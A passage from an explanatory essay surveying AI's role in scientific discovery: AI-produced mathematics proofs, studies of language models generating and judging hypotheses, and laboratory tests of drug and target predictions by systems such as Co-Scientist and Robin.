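| OpenAI's internal general model | October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 5.9% |

The last row comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. This estimate is similar to DeepMind's figure, but it may leave out the cost of failed attempts.

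The results in this table are hard to compare. DeepMind's specialised agent did better than Gemini had on problems from the same website, and OpenAI's general model then did better than both, but the attempts were months apart and every kind of system was improving fast. The systems also attempted different lists of problems, and problems already written in formal logic may be easier than most. No published comparison seems to have tested a general model and a specialised prover on the same problems with the same amount of compute.

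### How many proofs join distant fields

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents solutions to problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The problems range from sphere packing to quantum complexity, and an early version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced all the solutions. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the policy writer Dean Ball remarks that everyone will soon be able to use the same model for every problem in life, "no matter how mundane". OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to be the cost per problem and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

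Some of the ten problems involve two fields by definition. Connes's rigidity conjecture, which the model disproved, was that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras, which belong to a different part of mathematics. Experts on that conjecture must already know both fields, so it tests breadth less than the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed without reference to number theory.

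In October OpenAI released results on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so the model seldom needed elaborate software around it. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

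The best evidence of a distant connection in that release comes from Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose work it used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model used this trick in its solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". By contrast, one of the most famous October results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed), drew on more closely related mathematics. Leech and colleagues describe its proof as a new number-theoretic sieve that makes two existing methods compatible.

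Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, so a general model and an expert produced the proof together. The proof's length doesn't show how far apart its ideas are. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Terence Tao considers a solution complete when someone can give a talk about it and answer questions. Identifying which fields a proof connects requires the same kind of understanding.

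The broadest count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine commentators, was relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without any deep insight. But AI doesn't seem to depend on counterexamples more than people do. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. They were also 21% of OpenAI's October release.

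These totals don't show how many proofs drew on a distant field. One could try to measure that from citations, as Uzzi and colleagues did for scientific papers, but the model's papers may not cite all the work they drew on. Wood complains that the unit distance paper failed to credit closely related work, which was presumably in the model's training data.

Some of the connections have proved useful beyond the first problem. Four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, and others have applied them in theoretical computer science. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies number fields to another geometry problem and credits the decisive idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

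### Whether the model needed more than mathematics

The unit distance proof is the kind of new connection that Patel found missing in 2023, and a general model made it. This case suggests that a model needs knowledge from across mathematics to make such a connection, but it doesn't show that the model needs training in other fields. The proof uses class field towers, which a model trained only on discrete geometry would not have known about. Training on all of mathematics and nothing else would have given a model every fact it needed, but no one seems to have tested whether such a model could also learn to reason well enough.

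The term "general-purpose" can also mislead readers about how a model was trained. Developers train reasoning models on very large numbers of mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. OpenAI's model may therefore have had more training in mathematics than most specialised provers, and far more compute. If so, that could explain its success, and its knowledge of law or biology may have contributed nothing. But training on other subjects may also have improved its mathematical reasoning. The published results fit either explanation.

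The ease of checking ideas in mathematics is probably part of the explanation too. A model can follow an unlikely connection for a few pages, find by calculation that it fails, and try another, all within one attempt. Gowers observes that managing time is much less of a concern for AI than for people, and that AI can try hard at things that will probably fail. A biologist with a far-fetched idea usually has to run an experiment to find out that it's wrong. Breadth helps most where wrong ideas are easy to rule out, so the record in mathematics likely overstates what the same breadth would achieve in a laboratory.

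### Problems that somebody else had posed

In all these cases the model started from a problem that people had already stated. Bloom had collected more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and, where Erdős had been vague, worked out the most sensible version. OpenAI then gave its model a selection of them. Litt notes that AI has done its best independent work in mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, while a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

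The unit distance model still did much of what a scientist does to form a hypothesis. It had to treat the accepted answer as probably wrong, find a useful idea in another field, and adapt it. But it did not have to identify a question worth asking. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, says that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place".

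Gowers expects AI to become very good at this soon, and also at building theories and formulating definitions. Success will be harder to recognize there than in proofs, which Lean can check for correctness, because no program can confirm that a conjecture deserves years of other people's work.

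## Judging which hypotheses are worth testing

Outside mathematics, testing a hypothesis usually takes money and time. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues note in *SciPredict* (2026) that the choice of conditions for growing a protein crystal can make the difference between months of productive research and a dead end. Language models have made hypotheses easier to generate but haven't made experiments cheaper, so choosing what to test matters more than it used to.

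Even a mediocre judge can help. Suppose a model writes 1,000 hypotheses, 20 of them are right, and a laboratory can afford to test 20. Choosing at random would find 0.4 right ones on average. A judge that prefers the right hypothesis in 61% of right-wrong pairs would raise that to about 1, and one that does so in 69% of pairs would raise it to about 1.7. (This assumes that the judge's scores for right and wrong hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width.)

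### What authors thought of AI hypotheses

Earlier studies of AI hypotheses relied on small groups of scientists. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the authors of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas about their own research:

1. A language model extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. A filter discarded puzzles that gave a hypothesis away.
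2. Twenty-six general language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.
3. Each author rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them.

In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this from the literature, since scientists seldom publish null results. Preference training is a less likely cause, because base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

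The results on variety were better. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses as diverse as the authors' own. The other 19 models' hypotheses were more alike. Bisht and colleagues had found little variety among general models but had not compared them with humans. Bao and colleagues' result suggests that scientists might not have done much better, although the two studies measured variety differently.

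The authors were also biased. Each extra point they gave a hypothesis for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in their willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. All participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI. A judge that perfectly reproduced these ratings would therefore also favour safe and familiar ideas.

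### General models as judges

Bao and colleagues gave three general models the same instructions and rating scale as the authors. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' on any measure, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' 4.36.

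The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the authors had already done the research and often knew its results. Other scientists in the field might also have disagreed with the authors.

The three models also date from 2025, and newer ones agree with experts much better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts', slightly higher than the 0.57 between experts, and weaker models agreed less. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar figures for 50 proposals. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers, is less encouraging. Its 14 LLM judges matched the researchers' overall preferences 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, and did worst on feasibility. None of these studies asked authors about their own papers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement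 on Bao and colleagues' figure comes from better models rather than an easier test.

### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to score outputs. They started with Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters, and turned the ratings into pairs in which an author preferred one hypothesis to another. If the model gives hypotheses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the author prefers A is:

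P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model so that preferred hypotheses score higher, with a larger gap when the author's ratings were further apart. The model gives separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. On 5,000 pairs kept out of training, the judges agreed with the authors this often:

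| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a leading reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained 14-billion-parameter model, range over four fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |

Bao and colleagues report that their reward models beat the leading judges by up to 27%, a relative gain over judges that score one hypothesis at a time. Such judges do badly partly because they often give both hypotheses the same score, even though no pair in the test is a tie. When o4-mini compares two hypotheses directly, the reward models lead it by only a few points, though rewording the question changed o4-mini's answers.

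Including the author's own hypotheses in the prompt may also have helped the trained model. Authors tended to rate hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could have gained some accuracy just by measuring that similarity.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that independent human reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. This suggests that accuracy between 60% and 70% is respectable for this kind of judgment, but it doesn't show that the model is better than a reviewer, because those reviewers were judging whole papers, most of them in other fields.

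### One field or four

Bao and colleagues then compared this pooled model, trained on ratings from all four fields, with four models that each learned from one field. In each cell below, the specialised model's accuracy comes first and the pooled model's second:

| Field | Share of preprints | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 68% | 68.6 / 63.1 | 62.1 / 56.7 | 67.2 / 64.2 |
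| Medicine | 20% | 66.5 / 62.2 | 59.6 / 66.0 | 65.5 / 68.5 |
| Social science | 9% | 64.3 / 62.8 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 66.8 / 63.6 |
| Chemistry | 3% | 60.0 / 62.8 | 47.6 / 59.1 | 62.0 / 67.7 |

Specialisation clearly helped in biology and hurt in chemistry, where the specialised model did slightly worse than chance at judging feasibility. In medicine it helped only with judging novelty. Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers across fields share some standards for judging hypotheses but also have preferences specific to their field, which a model can learn only from enough examples.

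The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. Medicine supplied more than twice as many preprints as social science, although the numbers of ratings may have differed. All the models also used the same training settings. In a separate search, those settings were best for social science and close to best for biology, but the chemistry model worked best with a learning rate one-sixth as high. A better-tuned chemistry model might have narrowed the gap.

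If the pattern holds, specialised judges will be weakest in fields where scientists have produced few ratings to learn from. Research that joins two fields is an extreme case, because experts have judged almost no earlier work on a new combination. But the experiment doesn't show that such fields need a general-purpose assistant. The pooled judge is still trained for a single task, only on broader data. The specialised judges aren't fully narrow, since they too began as Qwen3-14B.

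A similar comparison that used citations came out differently. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would get more citations. Their version of Qwen3-30B was right for 82.7% of pairs, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. They also trained versions on computer science papers alone:

| Base model and training | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics |
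| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73.4% | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, computer science only | 82.7% | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, all fields | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, computer science only | 83.5% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all fields | 82.7% | 86.8% | 79.4% |

Specialising brought no clear benefit even in computer science. It lowered physics scores by about ten points with Qwen3-30B but hardly at all with Qwen2.5-32B, so how well a judge transfers to a new field seems to depend heavily on the base model. Predicting citations is a different skill from recognising a true hypothesis, and Tong and colleagues did not test any of their models' ideas in a laboratory.

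### Picking the real result of a study

Another way to judge a hypothesis is to predict what an experiment will show. Small models did surprisingly well at this in 2024. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for instance from a decrease to an increase. The task was to pick the real one.

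The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time, and answers from those with the most expertise on the topic were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen general language models averaged 81.4%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

The models didn't answer in words. The researchers measured the perplexity of each version, which is how surprising a model finds a text:

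perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the earlier ones. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Suppose a four-token text ends in "increases", and the model assigns its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The perplexity is about 4.0. The altered text differs only in its last token, "decreases", which has a probability of 0.05. Its perplexity is about 4.7, so the model's choice is "increases".

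Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed the models only the sentences containing the result, so the models must have been using the background and methods too. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models were right more often when the gap in perplexity was larger, which would help a laboratory decide when to rely on them.

Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, then asked how much of this required broad training. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on only neuroscience papers, 1.3 billion tokens in total. It scored 63%, level with the experts. An ordinary GPT-2 further trained on the same papers scored 63.5%. The model trained from scratch matched the experts only when it used a tokenizer (the program that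 cuts text into tokens) made for neuroscience, which kept more names of brain regions and chemicals whole.

Unlike the fine-tuned judges above, this model is truly narrow. One pass through its training text takes about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of Aguirre's figure for AlphaFold. It scored far below the large general models, but they also had far more parameters, training data and compute, so the gap doesn't show how much breadth contributed. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter general model on the same neuroscience papers raised that model's score by 3%.

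### Patterns and understanding

Later studies tested whether a model needs anything like a scientist's understanding to succeed on BrainBench. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on neuroscience text in reverse order did at least as well as models trained on normal text. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners and that their success is not evidence that they learn language as humans do. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and again found similar scores for forward and reversed text.

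This is weaker evidence against understanding than it may seem. P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), so a perfect model of the text would assign it the same probability whether it predicted the words forward or backward. The experiments show that a model can predict results without reading as people do, but they don't show what it has learned about the brain.

The bigger problem for choosing experiments is that selecting for low perplexity favors unsurprising results, so a model that selects this way will tend to reject true findings that contradict the literature. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts a different result, when the model's error could have pointed to a gap in the literature and a possible breakthrough.

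### Harder predictions

Choosing between two written results is also much easier than predicting one. Sehwag and colleagues collected 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, some of which required a number or an explanation. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of stated confidence. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

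Newer models have a milder form of this weakness. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models experimental evidence and asked for the probability of a related hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. But their stated probabilities were no more accurate than always answering 50%, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

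Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on this task. The best version for ranking reached 82%, and the experiments chosen using the trained model each yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen using the best frontier model. When they trained a version on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, it still gave probabilities on a realistic scale but lost its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. So training in neighbouring fields can teach a model how confident to be, but the model still needs some knowledge of the new field. The pooled judge that did well in chemistry had seen some chemists' ratings.

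### Ideas that cross two fields

None of these tests separately measures judgment of ideas that cross fields. BrainBench covers neuroscience, Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same field, and Bao and colleagues surveyed authors, who rated hypotheses about their own research.

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Experts identified 335 papers that combined different disciplines and picked out the earlier papers behind each combination. Ten general models then read the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers and judged whether combining each pair was a promising idea. For each real pair there were about ten random pairs from different disciplines. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted nearly all the real pairs but also about 58% of the random ones, so only about one in seven of the pairs it accepted was real. Claude Sonnet 4 instead rejected many real pairs.

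These models are now old, and stronger ones may do better. But the test would still be a poor measure of how well a model judges hypotheses, because a pair counts as promising only if someone has published the combination, and most random pairs are obviously hopeless. A scientist has to choose among combinations that all look sensible. Shen and colleagues also didn't test any specialised models.

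A laboratory without a general judge could have a different specialised model assess each half of a hypothesis. For Swanson's hypothesis, a model trained on nutrition could assess whether fish oil thins the blood, and a model trained on circulatory disease could assess whether thick blood makes Raynaud's disease worse. Both halves might pass even if fish oil thinned the blood too little to relieve the disease. The judges in Ought's experiment missed gaps of this kind when they saw one step at a time. A general model might detect them more often, but no published study seems to have compared the two approaches on cross-field hypotheses that a laboratory later tested.

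## Laboratory discoveries by specialised predictors and by general models

Laboratories have tested hypotheses from both narrow and general models, and some of the hypotheses were right. Each model's contribution is clearer when we know who posed the question, what the model was given, what it proposed, and what the experiment found.

### Halicin and other finds by specialised predictors

The best-known discovery by a narrow model is halicin, a compound that kills bacteria, which Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They tested whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped *E. coli* from growing, then trained a neural network to predict the result from a molecule's structure. The network scored about 6,000 compounds from a library of drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 compounds it ranked highest, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing,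 compared with 2 of the 63 it ranked lowest.

The researchers picked halicin out of the 51 partly because its structure was unlike that of existing antibiotics. Other scientists had studied it as a possible treatment for diabetes. Halicin worked against two kinds of infection in mice. The network's output included no reason for halicin's high score, and the researchers needed further experiments to find that it probably disrupts the proton gradient bacteria use to store energy.

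Victoria Deneke and colleagues studied how a sperm attaches to an egg, and already knew some of the sperm proteins involved. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), they searched for partners of these proteins with a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together, and the search picked out a protein called Tmem81. Experiments showed that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile, and that in zebrafish it helps form the site where an egg protein binds. AlphaFold's training did not cover fertilisation, so biologists had to work out what the predicted fit between the proteins meant.

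Narrow models can also propose molecules that no chemical library contains. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Aarti Krishnan and colleagues looked for drugs against gonorrhoea and MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium that infects skin and wounds. Their programs designed more than 36 million compounds and predicted which would work. Chemists made 24 of them. Seven were active against the bacteria, and two of those reduced infections in mice.

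In each case people supplied the question, the data and the test, and the model produced a ranked list. The computer scientist Ross King points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that people generally define the problem for a predictive model and choose the measure of success.

King's own work shows that a narrow system can do more than this. In the 2000s he and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose and ran experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, then revised the probability of each one. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam needed no knowledge of other fields, but people first had to translate what they knew about yeast into logical statements, and Adam could consider only hypotheses that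 could be expressed in the same notation.

### A cell model built on a language model

C2S-Scale is an intermediate case. Syed Rizvi and colleagues at Yale and Google (2025) describe it in *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*. They turned each cell into a "sentence" that lists its genes from most to least active, then further trained Gemma 2, a general language model, on tens of millions of these sentences. The largest version has 27 billion parameters.

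The immune system overlooks many tumours because the cancer cells display too few protein fragments on their surface. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display, but only where a weak immune signal called interferon was already present. The model predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without immune signals, and picked out silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

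In laboratory tests on a cell type absent from the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a modest one. Together they increased the display by roughly 50%. Google said that 10% to 30% of the model's top drugs already had support in the literature, but that nobody had reported this effect of silmitasertib.

C2S-Scale began as a general model, but here it did much the same job as the halicin network, ranking a list of drugs by a property that people had chosen. Google said that smaller versions could not make this prediction, which suggests that size helped. It is unclear whether Gemma's broad training helped, because testing this would require comparing C2S-Scale with an equally large model trained only on cell data.

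### Generating, criticising and ranking

General models can start from a much looser request. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system in which copies of Gemini 2.0 with different instructions work on a scientist's research goal. The system repeats a cycle:

1. **Generation.** Gemini searches the web, reads papers and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by writing out a debate between imaginary experts.
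2. **Criticism.** Another copy looks for errors and for earlier publications of the same idea. In the most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately.
3. **Ranking.** Hypotheses compete in pairs. For the leading ones, Gemini writes out a debate before choosing the winner.
4. **Revision.** Gemini combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions have to compete with the originals.
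5. **Feedback.** Gemini summarises the criticisms that keep coming up, and the system adds this summary to the instructions for the next round.

Gemini's parameters stay fixed throughout. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. As with the scores from Bao and colleagues' reward model, the gap between two ratings gives the chance, E, that one hypothesis beats the other. After the contest, a hypothesis's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, so E is 0.5 in a contest between two new ones. With a K of 32, a common value in chess, the winner would rise to 1,216 and the loser would fall to 1,184.

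Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were rated higher as it spent more time on the problem. The ratings came from debates judged by Gemini, so the rise does not show that later hypotheses were more likely to be true. In a small test with human experts, Co-Scientist's average rank among four AI systems was 2.36, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from random ordering.

The criticism step depended heavily on web search. When Gottweis and colleagues submitted ideas that scientists had already published, the reviewer rated their novelty at an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A general model may therefore fail to recognise a published idea even after training on an enormous amount of text.

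### Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat cancers that doctors do not already treat with them. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked candidates for leukaemia, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

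Some evidence already supported these three drugs. Doctors had tried one of them, binimetinib, with limited success in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist's new suggestion was to give it earlier, and an experiment on cell lines can't show whether that would work.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback. Experts chose three for testing, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration that halved each cell line's growth, so a lower figure means a stronger effect:

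| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and TK6. But two of the four leukaemia lines were harder to stop than TK6, the cells meant to represent healthy tissue, so KIRA6 might help only with some forms of the disease. The idea was also only partly new. Scientists had already explored blocking the same protein in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, as stated in Co-Scientist's own review.

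A second test concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and experts selected three. According to *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), two of the three types of drug aimed at these targets reduced fibrosis in small laboratory-grown models of the liver. One of the effective drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

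For a third test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain packages of DNA spread antibiotic resistance between very different species of bacteria, a question they had already answered but not yet published. After two days, its top hypothesis matched their finding that the packages use the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Because the answer was unpublished, Gemini could not simply have reproduced it from its training data. However, the same group had reported in 2023 that these packages take phage tails, and according to New Scientist, the system had access to that paper. The new part of the hypothesis was that the tails come from many kinds of phage, a much smaller step than it first appeared.

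### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, started with even less. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it only the name of a disease: dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a major cause of blindness in older people. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared them in pairs. The work went as follows:

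1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. It ranked first the idea of helping certain cells in the retina to swallow and clear away debris.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells to do this.
3. The researchers tested the top five on retinal cells. One was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and it increased the clearing of debris.
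4. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The halicin network could not have chosen the mechanism or the test. People still influenced the result. They carried out the experiments, replaced the retinal debris with fluorescent beads because the beads were easier to get, and wrote detailed instructions for the data analysis. Experts' earlier choices between hypotheses also shaped the instructions for the judge.

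The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that it increased the swallowing of beads 7.5-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent, but a human scientist's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The researchers also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the experiment doesn't show which drug is stronger.

The hypothesis has the same form as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. Scientists already knew that retinal cells clear debris poorly in AMD, and earlier papers had shown that blocking ROCK helps such cells clear it. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first suggestion of Y-27632 to one of these papers. Others had proposed ROCK blockers for wet AMD, a different form of the disease, but apparently nobody had proposed them for dry AMD as a way to clear debris. The connection was probably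 new, but all its parts came from research on the eye.

The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect. The FutureHouse team replied that finding it without their system would have been very hard, but agreed that it was not a "move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's surprising move in a game of Go. They make a stronger claim for another of Robin's candidates, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say that, to their knowledge, nobody had suggested this mechanism before.

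Robin also succeeded without much autonomy. The first version could choose which tools to use, but it almost always used them in the same order, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed sequence of steps. Under Aguirre's proposal, a system like this could count as a tool even though it is general, because people control what it does and when.

### GPT-4's drug pairs

The third example used much simpler software. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), including King, asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm a line of breast cancer cells but spare healthy breast cells. GPT-4 suggested 12 pairs. The team found none of them in the cancer literature, although scientists had tested several of the individual drugs on the same cells.

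The main score measured how much more effective a pair was than the better of its two drugs alone. Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three scored higher than both of the standard cancer treatments used as positive controls. The best pair, an antifungal drug and a blood pressure drug, scored 4.83, compared with 1.02 for the better control. The researchers then showed GPT-4 the results and asked for more combinations. It suggested four new ones using drugs from the first round, and three had positive scores.

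The controls were easier to beat than they might seem. GPT-4 had chosen them, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues admit that it might have been wiser to choose them themselves. The better control included cyclophosphamide, which has little effect on breast cells in a dish because the liver must first convert it into its active form. All the scores were also small enough that the researchers describe the effects as additive, meaning that the drugs did not clearly strengthen each other.

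GPT-4's explanations were often poor. For example, it suggested that furosemide would help kill the cancer cells by reducing sodium reabsorption, which happens in the kidneys. The pair that included furosemide still got a slightly positive score, so a successful test of a drug pair doesn't show that the explanation behind it was right. Testing randomly paired drugs would have shown how often pairs succeed without any hypothesis.

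### General models with specialised tools

General models can also use narrow ones. Co-Scientist, for example, can call AlphaFold to check an idea about a protein. Corin Wagen, who works on simulation software for chemists, argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that language models should keep using such tools however capable they become. He gives four reasons:

- **Expertise.** A good tool already contains the answers to many small technical questions, such as how to prepare a protein for a simulation. Without it, a model has to work these out each time.
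- **An outside check.** Language models mostly work with text and can struggle with three-dimensional shapes. Docking software, which calculates how a molecule might sit in a protein, can show that a molecule the model likes is too big to fit.
- **Cost.** Running a large language model to make a routine prediction is like doing long arithmetic in one's head when a calculator is available.
- **A record.** Scientists can see which calculations a model requested and judge whether they made sense.

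Wagen admits that he is biased as a toolmaker and that docking is bad at predicting how strongly a molecule will bind. His argument about cost is the most durable. Claude can already predict one kind of chemical spectrum about as accurately as some widely used software, so general models may eventually match many narrow tools, but a chemist with a million molecules to check would still want something cheaper.

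Luebbert describes an experiment with virus data that shows how much a tool can help. She and her colleagues gave several AI agents 120 requests, each for all the genetic sequences in a public database that met certain conditions, such as Ebola samples from people in Africa in the first half of 2014. The team knew how many sequences each answer should contain.

When the agents worked alone, their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, depending on the model. For the Ebola request, which should have returned 266 sequences, Claude Sonnet 4 found 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts. Such errors can change a scientific conclusion. The correct data put the common ancestor of the outbreak's viruses in January 2014, but one of the incomplete sets put it in 1922.

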